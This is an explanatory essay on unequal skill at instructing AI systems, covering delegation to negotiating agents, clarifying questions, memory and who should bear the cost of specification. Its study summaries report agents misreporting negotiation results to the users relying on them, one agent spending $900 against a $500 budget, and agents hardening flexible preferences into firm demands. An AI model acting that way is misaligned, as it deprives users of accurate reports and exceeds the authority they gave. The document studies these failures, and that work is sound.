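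Lazer and colleagues found that 83 percent of AI users with formal employer training saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67 percent of users without it. Employers probably offer training where AI is most useful, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of training. In information and technology, 74 percent of workers saved an hour or more, compared with 20 percent in hospitality and service.

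Paying for a better model can also widen the gap between people, because a better model narrows it only when the less skilled person gets the model too. In the worked example based on the formula of Jahani and colleagues, the new model halved the gap between Helen's result and Owen's because both had it. If Helen's employer buys it for her while Owen keeps the old one, the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.40.

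Even paying customers have to ration their use of the strongest models. Anthropic found that people with paid Claude accounts used Opus, then its most capable and expensive class of model, for 55 percent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. Students may have been more worried about reaching their usage limits, or a cheaper model may have been good enough for their questions. These figures cover only paid accounts, so they can't show how much worse off people are if they can't pay.

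Workers may not get to keep the time that AI saves. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available. At workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent said yes, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. An adviser who saves 21 minutes on each letter may be given more letters to write, and have no more time than before to learn a better way of asking.

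## What happens when an AI agent acts on the instructions?

Owen can read a bad letter before he sends it. An AI agent that arranged the whole repair for him could send the letter, read the reply and accept an offer before he looked. Suppose he tells the agent to get the boiler fixed quickly and not to fall out with the landlord. The landlord offers to send someone tomorrow if Owen pays half, and the agent, which was told about speed and friendliness but not money, agrees. With a chatbot, Owen would have seen the offer and realised he had a view about paying half.

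Agents also save people some effort. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a person may be unable to specify every step of a plan in advance, whereas an agent can work out the steps from a goal and some constraints. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't have to choose the turns. But the goal and constraints then have to cover situations that the person hasn't thought of.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies how such arrangements fail, notes that users get fewer chances to step in before an agent's actions take effect. Errors can also go unnoticed until they affect other people. In one case, an agent from the app-building service Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the mistake reached more than 170 apps.

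People are also giving AI agents bigger jobs. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* describes data from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showing that the share of users who assign it tasks that would take a person a full working day has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

### One car, one goal, hundreds of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much the instructions matter when an agent acts alone. Participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $21,000, for example, the seller gained $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

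Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling. They earned a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 gained, averaged over the two roles, so everyone had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected the results. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions and could test their drafts as often as they liked. According to Bronevetsky's notes on a talk by Imas (*Agentic Interactions*, 2026), the bad examples set rigid limits such as a minimum price, while the good ones described a strategy and overall aims.

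*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, gives the sample size as 299 people with agents and 304 in a comparison group who bargained for themselves. eLLMo sells simulated customers, so it has an interest in showing that prompts matter. The researchers paired the buying agents with the selling agents in a round-robin tournament, and all the agents ran on the same model.

Although the agents were identical models with identical goals, the variance of their outcomes was 16.5 percent higher than among people bargaining for themselves. That makes the typical distance from the average only about 8 percent larger, so the safer conclusion is that delegation did not make outcomes more similar. About 35 percent of the human deals split the $4,000 equally, compared with about 14 percent of the agents' deals.

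About 73 percent of the variation in how the agents divided the money depended on who wrote their instructions. Measured personal traits, including demographics, personality and negotiating experience, explained about 17 percent, and the text of the prompts explained 63 percent. These shares overlap because the prompts were the agents' only information about the people who wrote them, so a trait could affect the outcome only through the text.

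The researchers got the 63 percent figure using embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This method can show that the text predicts the result, but not which sentence led to the earnings. With about 300 prompt authors, it can also pick up coincidences unless researchers check it on prompts that weren't used to fit it.

Some disadvantages reversed when agents did the bargaining. Women did worse than men as sellers when people bargained for themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. So people who do worse in ordinary bargaining won't necessarily do worse when agents bargain for them.

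### Machine fluency

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent to pursue what its user wants, and suggests that it may become a new source of inequality. Machine fluency is close to prompting skill, but when agents compete, one user's skill can leave another worse off. Helen's excellent repair letter doesn't make Owen's any worse, but if their agents were bargaining over a car, every extra dollar her instructions won would come from him. Teaching everyone to write better instructions would then not increase the combined gains, except where it prevented a failed deal.

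The experiment shows that some people's instructions worked much better than others', but it is weaker evidence of a lasting personal skill. Each participant submitted one text for each role, so the author's effect can't be separated from that of the particular text. Someone who found a good strategy once might not do so again. Having the same people instruct agents on several unrelated tasks would show whether the same ones consistently did better.

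As in Anthropic's study of coding sessions, the measure mixes skill at giving directions with knowledge of the subject, in this case bargaining. Bronevetsky lists negotiating experience among the strongest measured predictors.

### Specification hazard

Imas and colleagues, too, compare instructions to an AI system with an incomplete contract. A common worry in contracts between people is moral hazard. For example, someone hired to sell a car may not try very hard, because the owner can't watch her. A commission helps because it gives her a reason to seek a high price even in situations the owner never mentioned.

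A user can't motivate an AI agent with a commission. When its instructions don't cover a situation, its behaviour depends on tendencies it acquired in training, which the user can't inspect. Imas and colleagues use the term "specification hazard" for the danger that an agent working from incomplete instructions will pursue something other than what its user wants. According to eLLMo, an agent told to "get the best deal possible" might avoid conflict or try to finish in as few rounds as it can. Either is a plausible reading of the request, and the user discovers which one the agent chose only after it has made the deal.

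Sometimes an agent breaks an instruction that is complete. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an experiment from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent negotiated a discount and then bought the phone for $900. A spending limit on the payment account would have prevented this, while more careful wording might not have.

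### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people have agents of different quality. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents sell their unwanted belongings to one another, with $100 each to spend. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. After that, nobody could intervene, and the agents could not ask them questions.

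The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the Opus-only runs was the real one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods.

For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more on average than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one pair of runs, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic cautions that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the averages overstate how much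 better they bargained.

People with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results of all the runs without knowing which model had produced them, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could be due to chance.

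The survey was too small to rule out that some people noticed. A person might also sensibly prefer the run that brought her a book she wanted over the one that saved her $5. But such losses are likely to stay hidden outside an experiment, as many failures in chat do, because a seller sees only the $38 she received for her bike and not the $65 another agent would have got.

The instructions also had gaps. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that Claude had guessed his taste so well, but he probably didn't need a second one. Telling Claude that he had a snowboard would have prevented the purchase, but he would have had to think of mentioning it in an interview that covered everything he might buy or sell.

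### Is the wording or the model more important?

Some employees told their agents to bargain in a friendly way and others told them to be aggressive, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining advantage was no longer significant. The company concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the bargaining instructions, and acknowledged some tension with the findings of Imas and colleagues.

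| | *Agentic Interactions* | *Project Deal* |
|---|---|---|
| People with agents | 299 participants | 69 volunteers from an AI company |
| Source of the instructions | Participants wrote them, with examples and practice | Claude's interview with each person |
| What was for sale | One imaginary car | People's own belongings |
| What people wanted | As much money as possible | Money, particular goods, or to be nice to colleagues |
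| Main difference tested | Whole bargaining strategies | Strongest model against smallest |

The two experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they varied different things. In the main experiment by Imas and colleagues, everyone's agent ran on the same model, so unequal models could not explain any of the variation. Imas also reports that better models made "not much of a difference", presumably when everyone got the better model. That would leave nobody with an advantage, and the two sides would still have only $4,000 to divide. *Project Deal* kept each person's instructions the same and put unequal models against each other. Who writes the prompt and which model runs it can therefore both matter a great deal when the other is held constant.

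Anthropic's interviews probably reduced the effect of instructions further. A person who would have typed five words still had to answer questions about prices and preferences, so even a careless participant ended up with a usable brief. Imas's participants were given examples and practice, but they had to write the strategy themselves. Anthropic's employees may also have differed less than Imas's participants in how well they could direct an AI system.

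Anthropic's test of aggressive instructions adjusts for sellers' asking prices. It had good reason to do this, since people who asked for more may have owned better things. But an asking price is also an instruction, and probably a more useful one than "negotiate hard". The adjusted result therefore concerns only the manner of bargaining and doesn't show that instructions in general are unimportant. The researchers also didn't assign the aggressive instructions at random, and with 69 people, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

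Another experiment also found little benefit from changing the tone of a request. In the 1,049 games reported in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), which involved fifteen agents, one agent tried to persuade another to hand over money. Rewriting the appeal produced equivalent results. The identity of the agent holding the money explained about half the variation in results, compared with about 2 percent for the identity of the agent asking. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. These results don't contradict what Imas and colleagues found about whole playbooks, because the requesting agents were not allowed to deceive and a plea for money leaves little room for strategy.

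Other evidence also suggests that the model matters. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) compared models on 160 buying and selling tasks, and the gap between proprietary and freely downloadable models was far larger than the variation between runs. Stanford HAI reports that, in the iPhone experiment, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than when the agents were equally capable. On a $20,000 car, that would be about $400, a tenth of the money that Imas's agents were bargaining over.

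Nobody can yet say whether the model or the instructions matter more in general, because the answer depends on how much each varies. A useful experiment would randomly assign people a strong or weak model, and also randomly assign them to write their own instructions or answer an interviewer's questions. Bronevetsky expects differences in wording to matter less as developers train agents specifically to negotiate, since the agents would respond more to a person's aims and less to her phrasing. He also notes that outcomes could vary much more when people want different things, which Imas's design deliberately prevented.

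### Does it help to stay involved?

A person with time to spare doesn't have to put everything into the first instruction. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 simulated negotiations with and without a user to consult. In some, the agent had a full description of the user's preferences and bargained alone. In others, it had to learn them from a user, played by the language model GPT-5.6 Terra, who could answer questions along the way and had to approve the deal.

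Agents with a user to consult won payouts 13.7 percent higher on average than agents bargaining alone. The gain was 7.0 percent when the user gave guidance only at the start and then left the rest to the agent, and there was no gain when the user was passive throughout. The agents bargaining alone already had all the preferences in writing, so the benefit probably came from advice on how to bargain. Owen might have less of that advice to offer than GPT-5.6 Terra does. Still, agents that also ran on GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6 percent, so the benefit didn't come only from pairing a weak agent with a stronger adviser.

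The effect of having a user varied widely between games. It raised payouts by about 36 percent in a simple negotiation over the price of one item, but by only 1.4 percent in a used-car sale. It made no clear difference in two games where the parties had to divide several kinds of goods. Negotiations also took longer with a user, at about five offers per agent instead of three, which would mean more interruptions for a real user.

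A user who stays involved has to rely on what the agent reports. In 13 percent of the negotiations with a user, the agent misreported what had happened, such as by saying the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48, or left out an important alternative. The rate was 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. People with less reliable agents therefore have more to check but may have no way to do so, since the simulated users couldn't read the conversation between the agents.

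Agents also turned flexible wishes into firm demands in 17 percent of negotiations with a user and 3 percent of those without one. In one case, a user described a price as a strong target but not a minimum, and the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable". This could cause problems for somebody like Helen, who wants her boiler mended but also wants to stay on good terms with her landlord.

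People's involvement can also make results worse. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested offers, one with a coach that commented on the person's own offers, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. Forty-four percent preferred the adviser and only 19 percent the delegate, yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. With the adviser or the coach, people often changed or ignored good suggestions.

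This supports letting an agent act without interference when it already knows what its user wants. The game assigned a value to each player's chips, so players had no tastes to describe and no neighbours to keep happy. But if Owen's agent thinks he only wants a quick repair, his habit of interfering might save him from paying half the bill.

### Agentic inequality

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue that agents could create inequalities unlike those of earlier technologies. They define agentic inequality as the disparities in power and outcomes that may arise when people differ in whether they have access to agents, how good those agents are, or how many they have. Quality includes an agent's intelligence, reliability, speed and access to other systems. An agent that can't see Owen's bank balance or open his email may serve him badly even if it runs on an excellent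 model.

One argument is that agents differ from better tools in two ways. A person or company can delegate to many agents at once, which is more like directing a workforce than owning a good computer. Agents also compete directly, so one person's advantage can become another's loss. In *Project Deal*, a small example of this competition, buyers with Haiku agents paid sellers with Opus agents an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus.

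A company with many agents can also spread the work of writing instructions over far more negotiations than a housing adviser can. A letting company could negotiate thousands of rents with the same text, while Owen negotiates his once a year. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could never afford to deal with one by one, so both gains and systematic errors spread across all those deals. The company would have reason to find and fix such errors, but Owen might not learn of an error in his instructions until the following year.

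Companies are also getting more practice with AI agents than consumers are. Wharton Human-AI Research reports that fewer than 1 percent of consumers use agentic tools like Codex, compared with 17 percent of people in companies. These figures are for a coding platform, so they may understate how many consumers use agents for shopping or travel.

Sharp and colleagues argue that setting complex goals for an agent may take a high level of digital literacy at first, but that technical skill should matter less as people delegate more in ordinary language. This is plausible, but even with an easier interface, people still need to know about the task itself, such as how to buy a car. Imas's participants wrote in ordinary language, with examples to follow and unlimited practice, and their results still differed widely.

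The framework treats domain knowledge and the ability to use agents strategically as "complementary factors" that affect how much people benefit, secondary to its three main dimensions of availability, quality and quantity. Imas's results suggest that these factors deserve more weight, at least in bargaining, because large differences remained even when everyone had the same model and the same number of agents.

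Sharp and colleagues also think agents could reduce inequality by filling in forms, pursuing benefits that people don't know they can claim, comparing prices and flagging deceptive ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) agrees that people with weaker agents are likely to lose to people with stronger ones, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequalities. It adds that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users.

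Whether Owen gains therefore depends partly on what he would do without an agent. If he now accepts every rent increase because he hates haggling, even a mediocre agent with a one-line instruction might save him money, although Helen's would save her more. But if the letting company starts using agents because tenants do, he could pay more than before. Sharp and colleagues add that people with few other resources are likely to depend most on their agents. Helen could ask a solicitor to look over a bad agreement, while Owen might have to rely on the agent that made it.

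## Can the system do the work of finding out?

Owen's agent agreed to pay half the repair bill because he had never mentioned money. It would have learned what he thought by asking him one question. Elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or observing choices, instead of waiting for a full instruction. It moves some of the work of specifying what the user wants from the user to the system, though the user still has to answer any questions.

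The economists Dewatripont and Tirole (2005), in *Modes of Communication*, treat understanding as joint work. In their simplest model, the chance that a message gets across is

p = xy

Here x is the sender's effort to explain and y is the receiver's effort to understand, each between 0 and 1. If either makes no effort, nothing gets across.

Suppose Helen's effort is 0.8, Owen's is 0.4, and the system's is 0.5. Helen then has a 40 percent chance of being understood, and Owen has a 20 percent chance. If a better system puts in 0.9, their chances rise to 72 and 36 percent. Helen gains twice as many percentage points as Owen because the system's extra effort helps more when the user has put in more. She could also keep her old 40 percent chance and cut her effort almost in half, to 0.44.

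Each side's effort also affects how hard the other tries. A sender gains little by explaining carefully to someone who isn't listening, so she explains less, and the receiver has less to work with. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when just getting started takes effort, a small loss of interest on one side can end communication altogether. Owen, for example, might reasonably go back to typing five words after three useless letters.

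They had people in mind, such as a mathematician and a journal editor. A chatbot doesn't get bored, and its y depends on what its developer has trained it to do and is willing to pay for. A human subordinate may be unable to start a job he hasn't understood, but a chatbot that has understood almost nothing still produces a fluent letter.

### When a question is worth asking

Answering takes effort too, so a system should ask only when

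chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of answering

If a system's guess has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess wastes 20 minutes, the expected loss from guessing is 6 minutes. A question that takes one minute to answer therefore saves 5 minutes on average. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected loss is 36 seconds, so the system should guess.

This calculation assumes that the answer removes any chance of a wrong guess. If the answer only reduces that chance from 30 to 20 percent, it prevents 2 minutes of expected loss instead of 6. The calculation also changes for someone who finds questions hard to answer. Each case in the table starts from a 30 percent chance of a wrong guess.

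| User | Minutes to answer | Chance of a wrong guess afterwards | Minutes a wrong guess wastes | Average minutes saved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, who knows the answer | 1 | 0% | 20 | 5 |
| Owen, who reads and types slowly | 8 | 0% | 20 | −2 |
| Owen, who answers quickly but is unsure | 3 | 20% | 20 | −1 |
| Owen, if he is also slow to repair mistakes | 8 | 0% | 40 | 4 |

A system designed as if everyone could answer in a minute would waste Owen's time in the second and third rows. But the last row shows why it shouldn't simply ask slow users fewer questions. People who take a long time to answer may also take a long time to fix a bad letter, or may send it without noticing the fault. Making the question easier is usually better than dropping it. Owen may not know whether he has a "social landlord", but he probably knows whether he pays his rent to the council.

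*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of the rule. Its system estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest positive result. If no result is positive, it acts. In tests with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the penalty themselves, so the tests don't show how much effort real people would put into answering.

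A question can be informative without being useful. The system would learn something new by asking the make of Owen's boiler, but the answer would hardly change his letter. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that agents were more successful and asked fewer questions when they chose questions by their value for the task rather than by how much information they would bring. An agent can also look for a missing fact itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks for one person, who is free to help with one task while an agent searches for information on another.

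### Do systems ask when they should?

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) offered early evidence that answering a model's open-ended questions could take people less effort than writing prompts, and sometimes capture what they wanted more accurately. Later tests looked at whether models detect that they need to ask.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, started with 500 real reports of software problems and used GPT-4o to shorten each one so that important details were missing. Coding agents then tried to fix each problem, either alone or after questioning a simulated user who had the full report.

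Agents that were required to ask questions performed up to 74 percent better than when they worked from the short report alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of the success rate it had with the full report, but Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent. Without encouragement, the agents almost never asked. When told that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 still did not ask about 44 percent of the incomplete reports. When told that questions were critical to success, it failed to ask about 18 percent of them, and it asked needlessly about only 3 percent of complete reports.

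Other models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder never chose to ask questions, whatever its instructions. With strong encouragement, Llama asked questions about 93 percent of even the complete reports, so its questions didn't indicate that anything was missing. When the models had to ask questions, Qwen asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, with similar success. Claude searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that a user might not know.

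Newer models still do much worse when they start with incomplete instructions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The researchers told the models to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before writing any code. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 percent of the tasks. For two smaller models, the researchers also measured how much the questions helped.

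| Tasks completed | No questions | After asking the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking the client questions recovered between half and two thirds of the loss caused by missing requirements. Misunderstanding the client was a smaller problem. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the nine models later described it wrongly only 3 to 6 percent of the time.

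The simulated client answered every question the models asked, and a second program checked its replies before the models received them. A busy client would be less patient and less clear, so the table shows how much good answers help but not how much effort it takes to provide them.

With everyday questions, systems often ask too little. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gave simulated users hidden preferences, such as a wish for plain words or reassurance. The 21 models tested had up to five turns to discover these preferences but asked only 1.42 questions on average. In 29 percent of cases, trying to personalise the answer made it fit the user worse than a generic one would have. Another benchmark, *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), found that models can uncover unstated preferences, but that their success varies widely by task.

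Training can improve the questions a system asks. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With a patient user, the model recovered 28 percent of the hidden details before training and 78 percent after. Training made almost no difference when the model couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

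They then tested the model with 76 people, who described a photograph and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained model, people answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished about 18 percent sooner. Their images also ended up closer to the photograph, though the gain was small on the similarity scale.

But the people using the trained model exchanged 37 percent more words with it, because each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. This was a good tradeoff for native English speakers whose first prompts were typically 74 words long, but someone who reads and writes slowly might prefer five short questions to three long ones. As in the experiments on copying pictures, participants had the target in front of them, so they could look up every answer.

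### When the user doesn't know the answer

Asking Owen whether he wants a rent reduction is little use if he doesn't know why a tenant might be due one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often form a preference only after learning something about the choice. They can answer some questions immediately, such as how much they want to spend. For others, they need to see examples or have something explained, such as the difference between two fabrics.

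The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. This suggests that "I don't know" is often a request for help, though the study doesn't show whether people would have been happy with the sweater.

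In a larger test, five models talked with simulated shoppers who could form some preferences only after suitable examples or explanations, and the models rarely gave that help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94 percent of the time when it had a complete list of preferences, but when it had to work with the shopper, the shopper ended up with the right item only 28 percent of the time. No model uncovered more than 54 percent of the preferences on average in any product category, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions per conversation, and a fifth of its questions were to confirm things shoppers had already made clear.

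The simulation didn't allow learning in any other way, such as by looking something up, so it probably overstates the loss. Saracay and colleagues raised one model's success rate from 36 to 46 percent simply by replacing its patchy descriptions of example items with complete ones. A system could tell Owen that tenants can ask for electric heaters, and for a rent reduction if the heaters raise the energy bill, and then ask whether he wants either. He would have more to read, but he would know enough to answer.

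Answering aloud could take less time and effort for people who find typing or spelling difficult. If Owen needs eight minutes to type an answer but two to say it, the question that loses him two minutes on average in the table would instead save him four. Rina could explain in Bengali, without having to write, that her baby sleeps in the cold room.

However, the program that turns speech into text can make mistakes. If it makes one answer in four unusable, Owen's saving falls from 4 minutes to 2.5. If it makes two in three unusable, he saves nothing. Such programs are likely to make more mistakes with accents and languages that are rare in their training recordings, so they may be least helpful to some of the people who would benefit most from speaking. A mistake can also look plausible, as when "the thirteenth" becomes "the thirtieth" in a letter about when the boiler failed. Someone who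 reads slowly may miss it unless the system reads the date back aloud.

These figures are only illustrations. The experiments on clarifying questions used written text and did not test speech with people who have low literacy, so it is uncertain how much speech would help them. Speaking wouldn't give Owen a date he had forgotten or help him know what he could ask for.

### Does answering questions make people careless?

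When the system replies, the user becomes the receiver and has to make the effort to understand. Dewatripont and Tirole describe a risk that arises when a receiver can approve a proposal without understanding it. If he trusts the sender enough, he stops examining the proposal, and the sender stops bothering to justify it.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues found something similar in *Is That Clear?* (2026), using an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Before answering, the assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Everyone received one good answer and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, one faulty answer offered a lock that users could install themselves, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

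People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the system's answers, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and accepted more of them unchanged.

| Answers accepted unchanged | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers | 39% | 52% |

People had some reason to be more accepting, because the answers now matched their preferences. They also did not become worse at telling good answers from bad, since acceptance rose by similar amounts for both. But being asked about part of a decision seems to have made them less careful about that part. They accepted 60 percent of answers with a fault in a part they had been asked about, and 43 percent of answers with a fault elsewhere.

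Questions can still be worth asking. Suppose one answer in ten contains a fault that would make the user lose 20 minutes, and a question makes people 13 percentage points more likely to accept it. The extra expected loss is about 16 seconds, far less than the 5 minutes that the question in the first example saved. The loss can outweigh the time saved if faults are common or very serious, such as a threat to withhold rent that puts a tenancy at risk. All participants spoke English as a first language, and most said they usually checked details when working with AI, so people who find checking harder might react differently.

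### What a system remembers

A system that remembers past conversations can avoid asking the same thing twice. It can store what a user has said, such as Helen's wish to stay on good terms with her landlord, or infer a preference from her choices. But people change, and the system may keep relying on something that is no longer true.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. One user liked to explore problems through Socratic questions, but after she became a chief executive she wanted direct advice. She mentioned the new job but not the new preference. Models had to choose which of five replies suited a user's current preferences.

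The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test included only questions that five other models got wrong without the history, so everyday accuracy may be better. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average. They were often wrong about unchanged preferences too, so outdated information explains only part of the problem.

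Better search through the history didn't help. In a smaller test, newer models were given only the relevant conversations, and GPT-6 Astra was right 27 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58 percent. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these figures by 22 and 11 percentage points. The user can therefore fix much of the problem by typing a sentence, if she realises that the system has the wrong idea.

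People, too, found some of these changes hard to infer. Given the old preference and the life event, at least two of three panelists picked the intended new preference in 87 percent of 60 cases. The researchers also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and found that about one in six planned events came with a large shift in several related preferences. A system that never updates will therefore often be right, but a new job or a new baby is a good time to ask.

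Preferences also depend on the situation. Li, Bose and colleagues give the example of someone who wants technical terms while studying for a medical exam but plain language when she has a medical emergency herself. A system that had stored "likes technical detail" would serve her badly in the emergency.

Memory reduces privacy, because the system has to keep facts about the user. Suppose Helen once asked for help with a budget after paying her rent late. If the chatbot has stored this, it might add an apology for late payments to her repair letter, and she would have to spot it before sending the letter. On a shared family phone, the system might also confuse one person's wishes with another's. A stored profile could also make answers worse, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues feared. Helen can turn memory off to protect her privacy, but then she has to explain herself each time.

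In principle, memory, like standing instructions, benefits frequent users of AI most. A mistaken memory also harms them more, though they are more likely to notice the mistake because they see it repeatedly.

Little evidence yet shows that a long history brings a large advantage. Saracay and colleagues reported minimal gains when they gave two models the shoppers' past ratings, but their detailed results show that the models chose the right item less often in all three product categories. Neither this test nor *HorizonBench* compared new users with longstanding ones. A good question works the first time someone uses a system, when there is no memory to draw on. Owen could have a different landlord by the time his boiler fails again, so asking him who the landlord is would probably help him more than a record of the last letter.

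## Who should carry the cost, and what has been tried?

Owen can answer a question about his landlord in a few seconds, but somebody has to decide that a housing chatbot should ask it. The developer could decide, or a charity that runs the chatbot, or a government that pays for it. Owen could also learn to mention his landlord unprompted, or go to an adviser who knows to ask.

The case for leaving the work of explaining to users is that they know what they want, they get the benefit, and once they have learned to explain a task, they can do so with any company's system. Employers choose the tools, know the job and profit from the output, so they have reason to pay for training. Developers can reduce the work for everyone at once by building systems that need less explaining. Governments can fund skills training and support for languages whose speakers would bring a company little revenue.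 Librarians, caseworkers and other helpers can talk with someone to find out what they need, then put the request to the AI system for them.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi considered a similar choice about accidents in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a £5 guard on a saw prevents injuries that users could otherwise avoid only by working at half speed. The manufacturer should fit the guard, and making it pay for injuries gives it a reason to do so.

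By this argument, developers should take on the effort of specification, because a developer fixes a problem once, while users work around it at every request. If a billion people each spend one avoidable minute a week, they lose about 17 million hours a week. If 50 engineers needed a year, or about 100,000 hours, to remove that minute, users would together save that much time in about an hour. Even if the fix saved each user only one second a week, they would save that much in under three days.

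Some fixes take up users' time, as when a system asks everyone a question that matters to only a few. Mistakes also affect everyone at once, as when automatic rewriting made people's copies of a picture worse.

The cheapest party also depends on what is missing from the request.

| What the system lacks | Who can probably supply it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The rule on which landlords have a 24-hour deadline | The developer of a housing chatbot | One instruction serves every tenant |
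| A company's records and house style | The employer | It has them already and can share them with all staff |
| Good text in a language with few speakers | A government | The benefit is spread over people who may never become paying customers |
| Owen's need for heaters, which he doesn't know he can request | A housing adviser, or a chatbot built with one | Owen can't supply a request he hasn't thought of |
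| Helen's wish to stay on good terms with her landlord | Helen | Nobody else knows it |

If "cheapest" means valuing people's time by their wages, the rule could give cleaners more of the work than engineers simply because cleaners earn less. Counting hours instead avoids this. The party that can do the work most cheaply doesn't have to be the one that pays for it. For example, a government could pay a developer to improve a chatbot's Bengali.

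### What developers can't know or may not pay for

Calabresi's rule fits best when one party can prevent the harm alone. Here the user and the system usually both have to act, because private wishes like Helen's have to come from the user. If users expected the system to do everything, they might leave out the few facts that only they know.

Developers may also earn too little from the people who need the most help to recover the cost of helping them. Suppose a £500,000 fix would save 200,000 people who write with difficulty 20 minutes a week each, or about 3.5 million hours a year in total. If one in 500 of them then took out a £20 monthly subscription, the developer would earn £96,000 a year. Recovering the £500,000 would take more than five years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

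Competition may not solve this, because people switch to a better product only if they can tell it is better. A tenant who never discovers the fault in a letter has no reason to complain or switch. A developer that charges by the token also earns a little from each failed draft, though it risks losing the customer.

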